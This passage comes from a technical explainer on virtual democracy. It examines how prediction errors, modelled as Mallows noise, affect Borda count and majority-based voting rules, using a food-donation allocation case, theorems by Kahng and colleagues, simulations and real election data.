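| p_k | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.934 | 0.992 |

With p_k, one can estimate φ without choosing a κ. If the test draws its pairs at random from the whole list, β is the average of p_k over all pairs. Ten options have nine pairs of neighbours, eight pairs two places apart, and so on down to one pair nine places apart. At φ = 0.5, the average accuracy is about 84%, which means roughly seven of the 45 pairs are wrong.

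For the 380 recipients in the food-donation replay, an average accuracy of 90% corresponds to a φ of about 0.95. At that level, two recipients who are adjacent in a voter's true ranking keep their order in the predicted ranking only 51% of the time, and the voter's true favourite lands in about 22nd place on average. If average accuracy is 83%, which is closer to what tests of the food-donation models found, φ is about 0.975. These figures are rough because the test questions used recipients made up by software instead of recipients from the real list. Even so, a model that predicts nine comparisons in ten correctly can be poor at picking out a voter's first choice from a long list.

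### What the model assumes

Kahng and colleagues give each voter a separate true ranking and draw the predicted ranking from a Mallows model centred on it. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, use the same construction to represent small random changes in people's opinions. Besides a definite true ranking for every voter, it involves several assumptions about the errors:

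- Errors are independent across voters. If one voter's model ranks a pantry too high, the others are no more likely to do so.
- All models are equally accurate, because one φ applies to everyone. The food-donation models varied widely in accuracy.
- No option is favoured. An option's chance of moving up or down depends on its place in the voter's true ranking, and never on its own features, such as its size or location.
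- Strength of preference doesn't matter. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which uses the Mallows model to study hiring, urges caution about its own results because the model ignores the candidates' underlying values. In a food-donation ranking, two neighbouring pantries are equally likely to change places whether the voter is almost indifferent between them or cares a great deal.
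- Errors are as common at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. The first two options change places as often as the last two.
- Large errors are rare. With ten options and φ = 0.5, the exact reverse of the true ranking is about 35 trillion times less likely than the true ranking itself.

Flanigan and colleagues regard the last of these as realistic for people, because a small shock rarely reverses someone's opinions. It is less obviously realistic for software, since one wrong weight reversed the whole ranking in the invented example of two pantries and a shelter.

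### Does the model fit?

Kahng and colleagues concede that many researchers doubt the Mallows model in its usual applications, but they call it "an unusually good fit" for virtual democracy. They train and test the software on pairwise comparisons, and the probability of a ranking under the Mallows model depends only on how many pairs are in the wrong order, so a measured β can be converted into φ.

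This argument gives a reason for counting errors in pairs, but it does little to explain how the errors arise. The food-donation software's errors come from wrong feature weights, which affect many pairs together. The software doesn't guess each pair separately and start again when it finds a cycle. The Mallows model also makes all rankings with the same number of wrong pairs equally likely, whereas a model with a wrong weight for travel time will keep making the same kind of mistake. The conversion from β gives the amount of noise to assume if the noise has the Mallows form. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare predicted rankings with complete rankings from the same people.

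In virtual democracy, a φ estimated on a short list may badly understate the noise on a long one. If φ stays fixed while the list grows, the Mallows model becomes more accurate on average, because more of the pairs are far apart. At φ = 0.5, average accuracy rises from 84% with ten options to 95% with 40 and 99.5% with 380. Boehmer and colleagues looked for this effect in media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and Tour de France stage results, and didn't find it. The rankings in each dataset disagreed about equally however long the lists were. For Spotify charts, the estimated φ was about 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 with 160. Boehmer and colleagues recommend a normalised version of the model, which raises φ as the list grows so that the expected share of wrong pairs stays the same.

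The Kendall tau distance may also be the wrong measure of error. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, replaced it with one based on how far each option moves:

d = Σ |π(i) − σ(i)|^α

Here π(i) and σ(i) are the places of option i in the two rankings, and a larger α makes long moves less likely. The best-fitting α was about 0.44 for college football and 1.10 for college basketball, so long moves were more likely in football rankings. With ten basketball teams, the learned distance raised accuracy on new pairs from 56.4% to 59.9%. The gains were smaller for football (52.6% to 53.5%) and for people's rankings of sushi (51.1% to 51.6%), where the standard model was slightly better at identifying the top choice. The right distance seems to vary with the kind of ranking, although the standard one is often almost as accurate on short lists.

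The most relevant experiment for choosing a voting rule appears in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2013). About 1,300 online workers ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, or four pictures by the number of dots. The researchers knew the correct order and collected about 6,400 rankings. They then applied several voting rules to the rankings from groups of ten voters, and to simulated votes.

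In simulations with Mallows or normally distributed noise, plurality was the worst rule for finding the top item, and Borda count was almost always the best of the simple rules. With real workers, Borda count was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes about the top item, while plurality was never the worst. Borda count recovered the whole ranking about as well as any other method, both in the simulations and with real workers. The puzzle results may have differed from the simulations because some workers tried much harder than others, but the dot-counting results also differed, and the workers in that task seemed much alike.

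These workers were all looking for one correct ranking, and the errors were made by people rather than by a predictive model, so the experiment doesn't directly test predictions of individual preferences. It does show that a rule that does best under Mallows noise can do poorly under real noise, and that the best rule may depend on whether one needs a winner or a complete ranking.

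## How Borda count withstands prediction errors

Under Borda count, an option's average points equal the number of options minus its average place in the voters' rankings. Wrong predictions move an option up in some rankings and down in others, so the errors partly cancel in the average. Kahng and colleagues prove that if the errors follow the Mallows model and one option has a large enough Borda lead over another in the true rankings, the predicted rankings are very unlikely to reverse the two options' order under Borda count.

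### The theorem

Let B(x) be the total Borda points of option x in the true profile and B̂(x) its total in the predicted profile, with n voters. Take any accuracy β above 1/2 and any small number ε. The theorem says that there is a constant T, which depends only on β and ε, such that for every s of at least T κ log κ:

if B(x)/n ≥ B(y)/n + 2s, then Pr[ B̂(x) > B̂(y) ] ≥ 1 − εⁿ

The accuracy test is assumed to compare the voter's favourite option with the option in place κ. The result holds for any number of options and any true profile, however divided the voters are.

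With n voters, the chance of a reversal is at most εⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With ε = 0.5, the chance is below one in a thousand for ten voters and below one in a million for twenty. A smaller ε strengthens the guarantee but requires a larger lead.

Kahng and colleagues were surprised that the required lead grows only slightly faster than κ. When κ is large, the predictions are noisy, because the software reaches its measured accuracy only on options that are far apart. Even if κ grows almost in proportion to the number of options, a lead worth a fixed share of the available points is sufficient once the number of options is large.

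### The proof

The argument starts with a single voter. It uses the insertion method described earlier, in which a new option lands i places above the bottom of the list so far with probability at most φ^i. Later insertions can only push it down. The chance that an option ends up at least s places too high is therefore at most

φ^s + φ^(s+1) + φ^(s+2) + … = φ^s / (1 − φ)

Building the ranking from the bottom gives the same limit for options that end up too low. At φ = 0.5, an option moves up by five or more places at most 6.3% of the time, and by ten or more at most 0.2%.

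For x to lose s points on average over all n voters, it must drop a total of at least ns places across their predicted rankings. With three voters and s = 2, that is six places. All six could occur in one predicted ranking, or two in each. There are 28 ways to divide six places among three voters, and the proof gives the probability of each the same upper limit, φ⁶/(1 − φ)³. This limit comes from multiplying the voters' separate probabilities, which is valid only if the prediction errors are independent across voters.

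Summing over all the divisions, with some generous rounding, gives this limit on the chance that x loses at least s points on average:

( 2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) · φ^s/(1 − φ) )ⁿ

where e is about 2.718. There are many ways to divide the loss, but φ^s shrinks faster than their number grows. Once s is large enough to bring the bracket below 1, raising it to the power n makes the probability tiny.

Suppose x truly leads y by 2s points. For y to catch up, either x must lose at least s points or y must gain at least s. The chance of a reversal or a tie is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these two events (a union bound), which is at most twice the expression above.

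To state the result in terms of measured accuracy, Kahng and colleagues replace φ with the upper bound from β and κ given earlier. The main term then becomes proportional to

s(2κ − 1) / c^(s/(2κ−1)), where c = β/(1 − β)

At β = 0.9, c is 9. The denominator starts to grow quickly only when s is several times κ. For the denominator to outweigh the numerator, s must be larger by a further factor of log κ, which is where κ log κ comes from.

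The central step adapts a result about many noisy copies of one true ranking. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) shows that an option's average place in the copies is probably close to its true place, with a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to the number of copies. Braverman and Mossel used the averages as a starting point for finding the most likely true ranking. Kahng and colleagues measure each option's movement from its place in each voter's own ranking, rather than in one shared ranking, so the same averaging argument works even when voters disagree completely.

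### How large a lead the theorem requires

With 100 voters and φ = 0.5, the bracket equals 1.20 at s = 6, so the theorem's limit on the chance of a reversal is above 1 and gives no information. At s = 7 the bracket falls to 0.69, and the chance of a reversal is at most 2 × 0.69¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a thousand trillion.

But s = 7 means a lead of 14 points per voter. With ten options, the lead can be at most 9 points per voter, when every voter ranks x first and y last. The guarantee can therefore never apply to ten options at this noise level. The table shows the smallest whole number s that gives any guarantee for 100 voters.

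| φ | s | Lead required (2s) | Options needed for such a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 points | 15 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 34 points | 35 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 62 points | 63 |
| 0.95 | 195 | 390 points | 391 |

The last row is close to the food-donation case. With 380 recipients, 90% average accuracy corresponds to a φ of about 0.95, and the largest possible lead is 379 points. So the explicit bound gives no guarantee for that system, even when comparing a recipient that every voter ranks first with one that every voter ranks last.

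Calculating the required lead from β instead of φ makes it even larger. If β is 0.9 and κ is 10, the actual value of φ is about 0.71, which requires a lead of 36 points. The proof uses an upper bound of 0.89 for φ, which requires a lead of 142 points.

These figures reflect the looseness of the proof more than Borda count's sensitivity to errors. At φ = 0.5, the position of an option in the middle of a long list has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Averaging over 100 voters reduces that to 0.23. If two such options are far apart in every voter's ranking but only one point apart on average, a normal approximation puts the chance of a reversal at roughly 0.1%. A one-point lead is therefore usually enough, although the theorem requires 14. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that errors average out whatever the true profile is, and simulations are a better guide to how large a lead is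 needed.

### The simulations

Kahng and colleagues simulated 100 voters and 40 options, with φ from 0.1 to 0.9. They first generated a true profile in one of three ways. In the simplest, every voter's true ranking was a noisy copy of the same base ranking. The other two split the electorate into two opposed camps. Each voter's ranking was a copy of the base ranking with probability 70% or 50%, and otherwise a copy of its exact reverse.

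They then repeatedly drew predicted rankings around each voter's true ranking, using the same φ, and counted how often Borda count reversed each pair of options. They grouped the pairs by the size of the true lead, in steps of one point per voter.

With a single camp and φ of 0.3 or less, no pair was ever reversed. At higher noise levels, errors were concentrated among pairs with small leads and quickly became rarer as the lead grew. The table gives the highest error rate in each plot, read approximately from the graphs. Its second column translates φ into average pairwise accuracy, using a formula that Boehmer and colleagues quote for the expected number of wrong pairs:

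mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), with i running from 1 to m

| φ | Average accuracy with 40 options | Highest error rate, one camp | Camps of about 70–30 | Camps of about 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97% | 0.7% | 18% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The row for φ = 0.8 matches the 83% accuracy that Lee and colleagues measured for the food-donation models. At that accuracy, Borda count got the closest pairs wrong about 40% of the time, not much better than chance.

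Kahng and colleagues conclude that the error rate depends on the size of the lead and not on how the true profile was generated. The top row seems to contradict this, since the highest error rate rises from below 1% to about 40% as the electorate becomes more divided. This is probably because each group of pairs covers a whole point, so leads of different sizes all count as less than one point. With one camp and φ = 0.4, neighbours in the base ranking are typically 0.7 to 1 point apart. With camps of 70 and 30 voters, the opposing votes cancel and the distance falls to between 0.3 and 0.4. With equal camps it is close to zero.

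So the conclusion probably holds, but it is less reassuring for a divided electorate than it seems. The theorem and the simulations both show that large leads withstand prediction errors, but opposed voters produce few large leads. If 55 voters belong to one camp and 45 to the other, even the first and last options in the base ranking are less than four points apart, out of a possible 39.

The error rates also vary between runs. The conference version of the paper by Kahng and colleagues shows a peak of about 3% for one camp at φ = 0.4 and 16% at φ = 0.5, compared with 0.7% and 10% in the full version. Both versions describe the method the same way. Random differences between the generated profiles may explain the gap, because a few unusually close pairs can raise the rate for the whole group.

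The error rates for 40 options don't apply to shorter or longer lists, because the noise at a fixed φ gets milder as the list gets longer.

More importantly for choosing a voting rule, the simulations tested only Borda count. They measure how often it reverses a pair, but not whether plurality or a majority-based rule would have done better on the same predicted rankings.

### What happens in a very large electorate

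Adding voters removes the random variation in each option's average score, but doesn't necessarily cancel out the prediction errors, because the average settles at its expected value, which may differ from the true one. Errors can only move a voter's true first choice down and their true last choice up, so they pull both towards the middle.

The formula for p_k, the chance that two options k places apart keep their order, shows how strong this pull is. An option's Borda points in a predicted ranking are the number of options below it, so its expected points are the sum of its chances of being ranked above each of the others. Compare the options in places j and j + 1 of a voter's true ranking. Their sums are the same except for two terms. The higher option has an extra rival m − j places below it, which it beats with probability p_(m−j). The lower option instead has an extra rival j places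 above it, which it beats with probability 1 − p_j. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected difference in points:

p_j + p_(m−j) − 1

In the true ranking this step is always exactly one point.

With three options, both steps equal p_1 + p_2 − 1. At φ = 0.5 that is 0.43 points, so first, second and third place are worth 1.43, 1 and 0.57 points on average instead of 2, 1 and 0. Every lead shrinks to 43% of its true size, but the same option stays ahead. In a large enough electorate, Borda count therefore gives the same order with the predictions as with the true rankings, unless there is a tie.

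Suppose that 60% of voters rank a, b, c and 40% rank b, c, a, as in the earlier electorate of five. Under their true preferences, b leads a by 0.2 Borda points per voter, and prediction errors reduce the expected lead to 0.086. Option b still comes out ahead about 75% of the time with 100 voters, and 95% of the time with around 600.

From four options upwards, the steps are no longer equal. The table shows the calculation for ten options at φ = 0.5.

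| True place | True points | Expected points in the prediction | Step down to the next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.01 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.35 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.60 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.79 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.93 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.07 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.21 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.99 | – |

A separate formula from Boehmer and colleagues confirms the top row. It gives the true favourite an average position of 1.99, worth 8.01 Borda points.

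Because the steps differ, a one-place preference at the top of a ranking now counts for less than a one-place preference in the middle. Suppose 55% of voters rank x first and y second, while the other 45% rank y fifth and x sixth. In the true profile, x leads by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 points per voter. In the predicted profile, its expected lead is

0.55 × 0.659 − 0.45 × 0.868 = −0.03

so y overtakes x. With 100 voters the result is close to a coin toss. With tens of thousands of voters, the wrong order becomes almost certain, because the averages settle on the wrong side of zero. Adding voters makes Borda count less reliable here.

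This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only much larger leads. Trying all combinations of places for x and y shows that, with ten options at φ = 0.5, such a reversal can happen only if the true lead is at most about 0.25 points. Any larger lead survives if there are enough voters, whereas the theorem's bound can't rule out a reversal even at a lead of 9 points.

The zone is much wider on long lists. With 380 options and φ = 0.95, a voter's true favourite falls to 20th place on average and loses 19 points, while options far from both ends of the ranking barely move on average. Suppose half the voters rank x first and y 190th, and the other half rank y 100th and x 280th. The true averages are 239.5 points for x and 235 for y. The predictions lower x's average to about 230.3 and leave y's at about 234.7. With 100 voters, the predictions put y ahead of x more than 80% of the time.

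In the food-donation setting, this effect would lower the score of a recipient that some voters rank first and others rank low, while a recipient that everyone ranks in the middle would keep its points. Borda count already favours broadly acceptable options, and prediction errors of this kind slightly strengthen that tendency.

### Other scoring rules

Borda count is a positional scoring rule, meaning that it awards a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Kahng and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to any such rule that gives strictly fewer points for each lower place. They don't prove this, and Kahng repeats it two years later, still as an expectation. Kahng and colleagues focus on Borda count because it is practical and easy to explain.

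The proof carries over easily because it limits how many places an option moves, and each place changes the option's score by at most the largest step between neighbouring places on the rule's points scale. If that step is D points, a true lead of 2sD is enough for the same guarantee, though the rule may not be able to produce leads that large.

Borda count has an advantage here because its steps are all equal. With ten options, its largest possible lead is nine times its largest step, the highest ratio any scoring rule can have. Plurality doesn't meet the condition of strictly decreasing points. Its only step is between first and second place, and its largest possible lead equals that step, so this argument never gives plurality a guarantee. A rule that awards 10 points for first place and then 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 0 falls in between, because its largest possible lead is 10 points,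 five times its largest step of 2.

A rule can perform well despite a weak guarantee, as comparing Borda count's own bound with the simulations shows. Still, the ratio suggests why equal steps in points help. If most of a rule's drop in points comes at one boundary in the ranking, its result depends heavily on whether the software places options on the correct side of that boundary. Under Borda count, misplacing an option by one place changes its score by one point anywhere in the ranking.

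## How prediction errors overturn majority-based rules

Majority-based rules compare two options by counting how many voters prefer each, however far apart the voters rank them. But the software predicts a voter's order more accurately when the two options are far apart in that voter's ranking. If most voters prefer one option by a single place and the rest prefer the other by many places, the software will get the order wrong for many voters in the majority and hardly any in the minority. The minority's option can then win the predicted vote, and adding voters makes that result more certain.

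Kahng and colleagues prove this in their second theorem. The theorem holds for any φ between 0 and 1, any number of options from three upwards, and any small probability δ. For every large enough number of voters n, there is a true profile in which the majorities form an order without cycles and the winner of each head-to-head contest leads by at least a fixed share of n. Yet with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted majorities form a different order, also without cycles, so every majority-based rule fails on this same profile.

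### A 70–30 majority that usually disappears

The profile in the proof has only two kinds of voters. With ten options, a to j, and 100 voters, it could look like this:

- 70 voters rank a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i, j.
- 30 voters rank b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i, j, a.

Option a beats each of the others by 70 to 30, and all the voters rank the others in the same order. Every majority-based rule therefore returns the first group's ranking.

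Now suppose the software predicts these rankings with φ = 0.5. In the first group, a and b are neighbours, so the software keeps them in order with probability 0.667. In the second group they are nine places apart, and it wrongly puts a above b with probability 0.008. The expected share of predicted votes for a over b is

0.7 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.469

By a normal approximation, b wins the predicted contest in about 64% of cases with 20 voters (roughly the size of the food-donation panel), 78% with 100 voters and 99% with 1,000.

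| Contest | True share for a | Expected predicted share for a |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 70% | 46.9% |
| a against c | 70% | 53.7% |
| a against d | 70% | 59.4% |
| a against j | 70% | 79.5% |

Option a loses to b but still beats the rest, so with enough voters the predicted order is b, a, c, d and so on. Option a's predicted share of the vote against j is higher than its true share, because here the majority ranks the two options far apart and the minority ranks them close together.

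The proof has to exclude cycles, since a majority-based rule may give any result when the predicted majorities form one. The predicted majorities keep b to j in order because every voter agrees on that order and the software predicts each neighbouring pair correctly more often than not. In both groups, option a's expected share of the vote against each option rises steadily down the list. Once a beats one option, it therefore beats all those below and can't create a cycle, provided there are enough voters for the actual counts to stay close to their expected values.

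Instead of a 70–30 split, Kahng and colleagues choose the size of the first group by a formula that keeps a's share of the predicted vote comfortably below 50%. For ten options at φ = 0.5, the formula gives 62.4%, and b overtakes a in about 98% of cases with 100 voters. At φ = 0.1 it gives 52.5%, so the "large" majority in the theorem can be quite small when the predictions are good.

### Why narrow preferences count for less

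A voter who prefers one option to another adds one vote to its lead in the true profile. In the predicted profile, a voter whose two options are k places apart adds a vote with probability p_k and subtracts one with probability 1 − p_k. The average contribution is the voter's effective weight:

p_k − (1 − p_k) = 2p_k − 1

At φ = 0.5 the weights are as follows.

| Places apart (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
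|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weight | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

In the 70–30 profile, the majority's votes are worth 70 × 0.333 = 23.3 on average and the minority's are worth 30 × 0.984 = 29.5, so b leads by about six votes in expectation. Adding more voters doesn't help because the weights stay the same.

Borda count also gives more weight to wide preferences, because a voter who ranks one option k places above another adds k points to its lead. Prediction errors therefore make a majority count behave more like Borda count. With ten options and almost no noise, a nine-place preference counts the same as a one-place preference. It counts about three times as much at φ = 0.5 and 6.3 times as much at φ = 0.95, compared with nine times under Borda count. As φ approaches 1, the weight of a k-place preference becomes proportional to k + ½, so the expected lead in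 the predicted vote becomes proportional to the true Borda lead plus half the true lead in votes.

If all voters share one true ranking, these unequal weights do no harm, because there is no minority to benefit from them. The more common prediction for each pair is then correct. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) introduces the family of pairwise-majority consistent rules and proves that, under Mallows noise, every rule in the family recovers the true ranking with high probability from a number of votes that grows only logarithmically with the number of options. No rule can improve on this rate, and plurality needs exponentially many votes. The Kemeny rule, already known as the best estimator of a single hidden ranking, needs the fewest votes of all. With ten options and φ = 0.5, 100 predictions of one shared ranking are enough to recover it more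 than 99% of the time.

So with the same noise, these rules are close to ideal when there is one correct ranking, but can fail badly when each voter has a different one.

### How large a majority has to be

In the two-group profile, let α be the share of voters who prefer a to b by one place, while the rest prefer b by m − 1 places. Write w_k for the effective weight 2p_k − 1. Option a keeps its expected majority if

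α w_1 > (1 − α) w_(m−1)

and the critical share, at which the predicted vote is evenly split, is

α = w_(m−1) / (w_1 + w_(m−1))

At φ = 0.5, the critical share is 61.1% for three options, 70.3% for five and 74.7% for ten. As the list grows, w_(m−1) approaches 1, because the software almost never reverses the order of the first and last options. Since w_1 = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), the critical share approaches (1 + φ)/2, which is 75% at φ = 0.5.

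The five-voter electorate from the earlier sections has this shape too, with three voters who rank a, b, c and two who rank b, c, a. Its 60% majority is just below the critical share of 61.1%, so in a large enough electorate with the same proportions, errors at φ = 0.5 would be nearly certain to put b ahead. That would take tens of thousands of voters, because the expected vote is so close (49.5% for a).

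The limit also implies that if more than (1 + φ)/2 of the voters prefer one option to another, a lead of more than φ times the number of voters, the expected predicted majority is on the same side whatever the rest of the profile looks like. This threshold comes from the worst arrangement for a majority, in which its members rank the two options one place apart and their opponents rank them at opposite ends of the list. If every majority exceeds this threshold and the majorities form an order, all the majority-based rules return the true order from predicted rankings, given enough voters. With ten options and φ = 0.5, a 90–10 majority survives in about 99% of cases with 100 voters, even in the worst arrangement.

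How demanding this condition is depends on φ, which nobody has measured. The earlier conversion from β = 0.9 gave a φ of 0.11, 0.71 or 0.85, depending on how far apart the tested options are. The corresponding limits are 55.5%, 85.5% and 92.5%. For the 380 food recipients, with φ near 0.95, the limit is 97.5%. If 97 of 100 voters ranked one pantry one place above another, and the remaining three ranked it last and the other first, the expected vote would still favor the other pantry. With so few voters, though, the result would be little better than a coin toss.

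### Borda count never agreed with this majority

In the 70–30 profile, Borda count ranks b first instead of the majority's choice, a, even with perfect predictions. On the true rankings, b gets 8.3 points per voter and a gets 6.3, which ties it with d for third place. In the predicted profile, the expected scores are 7.5 for b and 5.9 for a, so b still wins.

For someone who thinks *a* should win, Borda count is therefore reliably wrong. A majority-based rule puts *a* ahead of *b* when predictions are perfect, and with 100 voters it still does so in about a fifth of cases when they are noisy. The theorem is a reason for this person to want better predictions, or a way to count votes that allows for the errors, but not to switch to Borda count.

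In the two-group profile, whenever errors reverse the expected majority, the minority has already won on Borda points. This is because a preference of m − 1 places has at most m − 1 times the effective weight of a one-place preference, and Borda count gives it exactly m − 1 times the weight.

That doesn't make the problem merely a disagreement between two rules, because errors can also reverse a majority that Borda count supports. Suppose 100 voters rank ten options, and consider only x and y:

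| Voters | Place of x | Place of y |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5th | 6th |
| 25 | 1st | 10th |
| 45 | 6th | 1st |

Option x beats y by 55 votes to 45 and leads by 0.3 Borda points per voter. At φ = 0.5, its expected share of the predicted votes is only 47.8%, and y overtakes it in about 76% of cases. Its expected Borda lead shrinks to 0.24 but stays positive. In a large electorate with these proportions, x would stay ahead under Borda count but almost certainly not under a majority-based rule. Many of x's supporters rank it only just above y. Some rank it far above y, but the extra distance adds little to their effective weight.

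Some profiles give the opposite result. In the earlier example where a small Borda lead was reversed, 55% of voters ranked x one place above y near the top of the list, and 45% ranked y one place above x in the middle. These voters all have the same effective weight, so x still gets an expected 51.7% of the predicted votes, and a majority-based rule ranks the pair correctly in a large enough electorate.

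### Comparing the two theorems

Kahng and colleagues conclude that Borda count's definition of a margin is inherently more robust than the majority-based one, but they acknowledge that the two theorems are "not directly comparable", because one measures the lead in points and the other in votes. Unlike a lead in votes, a lead in points reflects how far apart the voters rank two options, which determines how often the software confuses them.

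The theorems also differ in scope. The positive one covers every profile in which one option has a sufficiently large Borda lead over another, while the negative one shows that a bad profile exists for majority-based rules, with a lead that can be well below the safe level of φ times the number of voters. It would be fairer to compare how large a lead each rule needs. With 100 voters and φ = 0.5, the theorem for Borda count requires a lead of 14 points per voter, which is impossible with ten options, while a majority-based rule is safe in expectation with a lead of more than 50 votes. With 380 options, 14 points per voter is under 4% of the largest possible lead, but the majority-based rule still needs more than 50 votes to be safe against every arrangement.

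Borda count has an advantage on long lists, where moderate differences in average rank amount to many points, but the theorems don't establish the same advantage on short lists.

### Should the 70% have won?

Whether choosing b is a mistake depends on an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Borda and Condorcet began it in the 18th century, and it is still not settled. A defender of majority rule can point out that a would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. If the group chose b, 70 of the 100 voters would have reason to demand a switch to a, and they would win the vote.

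A majoritarian can also deny that places in a ranking measure strength of preference. The 30 voters rank eight options between b and a, but these could be eight nearly identical pantries on the same street. Without them, the minority ranks b just one place above a. Borda count then puts a first, and at φ = 0.5 a also keeps an expected 57% of the predicted votes. So whether a or b wins depends on eight options that every voter ranks below b. As long as the majorities form no cycle, majority-based rules normally compare two options without regard to any third, but prediction errors remove this protection.

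In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) defends the opposite view. If we know nothing in advance that distinguishes the options, a voter who ranks a third option between two others probably has a stronger preference between those two than a voter who ranks it above or below both. Arrow's independence condition forces a voting rule to ignore this evidence. Maskin relaxes the condition so that the collective order of two options may also depend on how many options each voter ranks between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this relaxed condition together with several much weaker ones.

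One of Maskin's examples shows how closely a noisy majority count can follow Borda count. In it, 55% of voters rank a over b over c, and 45% rank b over c over a. If the second group then moves c to the bottom, no voter's order of a and b changes, so a keeps its 55% majority over b.

| Second group's ranking | Borda winner | True share for a over b | Expected predicted share at φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
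| b, c, a | b | 55% | 47.4% |
| b, a, c | a | 55% | 51.7% |

In a large electorate, the majority winner among the predicted rankings changes whenever the Borda winner does. The expected majority between two options in the predicted rankings depends only on each voter's order of the two and the number of options between them, which is the information Maskin's condition allows a voting rule to use.

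Maskin's argument supports giving some weight to distance, but it doesn't show that a gap of nine places deserves nine times the weight of a gap of one. That weighting would be right on average if, for example, each voter's utilities were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With ten options, the expected difference in utility would then be 1/11 between neighbours and 9/11 between first and last. If b won instead of a, the 70 voters would lose about 6.4 units of utility in total and the other 30 would gain about 24.5. The assumption of ignorance is less justified in virtual democracy than in an election, because the software has data on the features of every option and can detect whether eight pantries are nearly the same.

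The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda count in another way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an example from Condorcet. Among 81 voters, a beats b by 41 to 40, but b wins on Borda points by 109 to 101. Saari sets aside 33 voters whose rankings form two balanced cycles because, he argues, their opinions cancel out. Of the remaining 48, 28 rank b, a, c and 20 rank a, b, c, so b should win. At φ = 0.5, prediction errors also shift the expected majority to b, by about 1.4 votes. But Saari's argument doesn't apply directly to the 70–30 profile, which contains only two of the ten rankings that a balanced cycle would need, so the case for b there has to rest on strength of preference.

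*Balancing Democracy*, by Nitzan and Nitzan, compares majority rule and Borda count by how far each can be expected to erode the principle it violates. Majority rule violates respect for strength of preference, and Borda count violates respect for the majority. By this measure, majority rule does better.

If the aim is to choose options with high total utility, noise can even improve the guarantees for a majority-based rule. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, study the worst possible ratio between the average utility of the best option and that of the winner. When rankings follow utilities exactly, this ratio has no upper limit for either Copeland's method or Borda count, because a ranking shows nothing about how much a voter cares. They then let voters rank the options by the Plackett-Luce model, in which small differences in utility lead to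 more mistakes than large ones. For utilities between 0 and 1 and a very large electorate, the ratio is at most

t (1 + e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−t))

for both rules, where a higher t means less noise. At t = 5 the limit is about 5.07, so the winner has at least 19% of the best option's average utility.

Alipour and Goyal model noise in the voters' own rankings, but their calculation would also apply to software whose errors followed the same pattern. A reversed majority may be an improvement by their standard, though it is always a failure by the standard of robustness.

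### How unusual the profile is

The 70–30 profile, where a majority and Borda count disagree, is an extreme case, with only two rankings and the widest possible gap between narrow and wide preferences. Real elections offer some evidence of how often such disagreements occur. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) applied five versions of Borda count to 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. In 228 of them, one candidate had a majority of first places, and each version elected that candidate in all but three or fewer. In 419, one candidate beat all others head to head, and the versions elected somebody else in 2.6% to 5.5% of these elections.

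One of the exceptions was a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives. Sarah Vance had about 52% of the first-place votes, but over 90% of the voters who ranked one of the two independents first ranked Vance last or did not rank her. Two of the five versions chose Louis Flora, one of the independents.

These figures suggest that large conflicts between a majority and Borda count are uncommon in public elections. But most of those elections had eight or fewer candidates. A list of 380 food recipients leaves much more room for one group to rank two recipients close together while another ranks them far apart, and a panel of donors, volunteers and pantry directors may well divide in that way. The figures also don't cover cases like the 55–45 example, where both rules favour the same option until errors reverse the majority.

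## How often different rules change their result under random errors

The theorems for Borda count and against majority-based rules concern profiles with large leads or carefully arranged voters, so they don't show how the rules behave on average. Theoretical computer scientists study this as noise stability. They draw a profile at random, corrupt some of the votes, and calculate how often the winner stays the same.

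In most of this work, each vote has probability q of being replaced by a new vote drawn uniformly at random. The original votes are also uniformly random, and the voters are independent.

### Majority rule with two options

With two options, a random replacement matches the original vote half the time, so q = 1% changes only about one vote in 200. In a large electorate, the majority winner nevertheless changes with probability

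arccos(1 − q) / π

which is 4.5% at q = 1% and 14.4% at q = 10%. The reason is that random electorates produce close results. With n voters, the lead is typically around √n votes, and corruption shifts it by an amount proportional to √(qn). Cutting q to a quarter therefore only halves the chance of a new winner.

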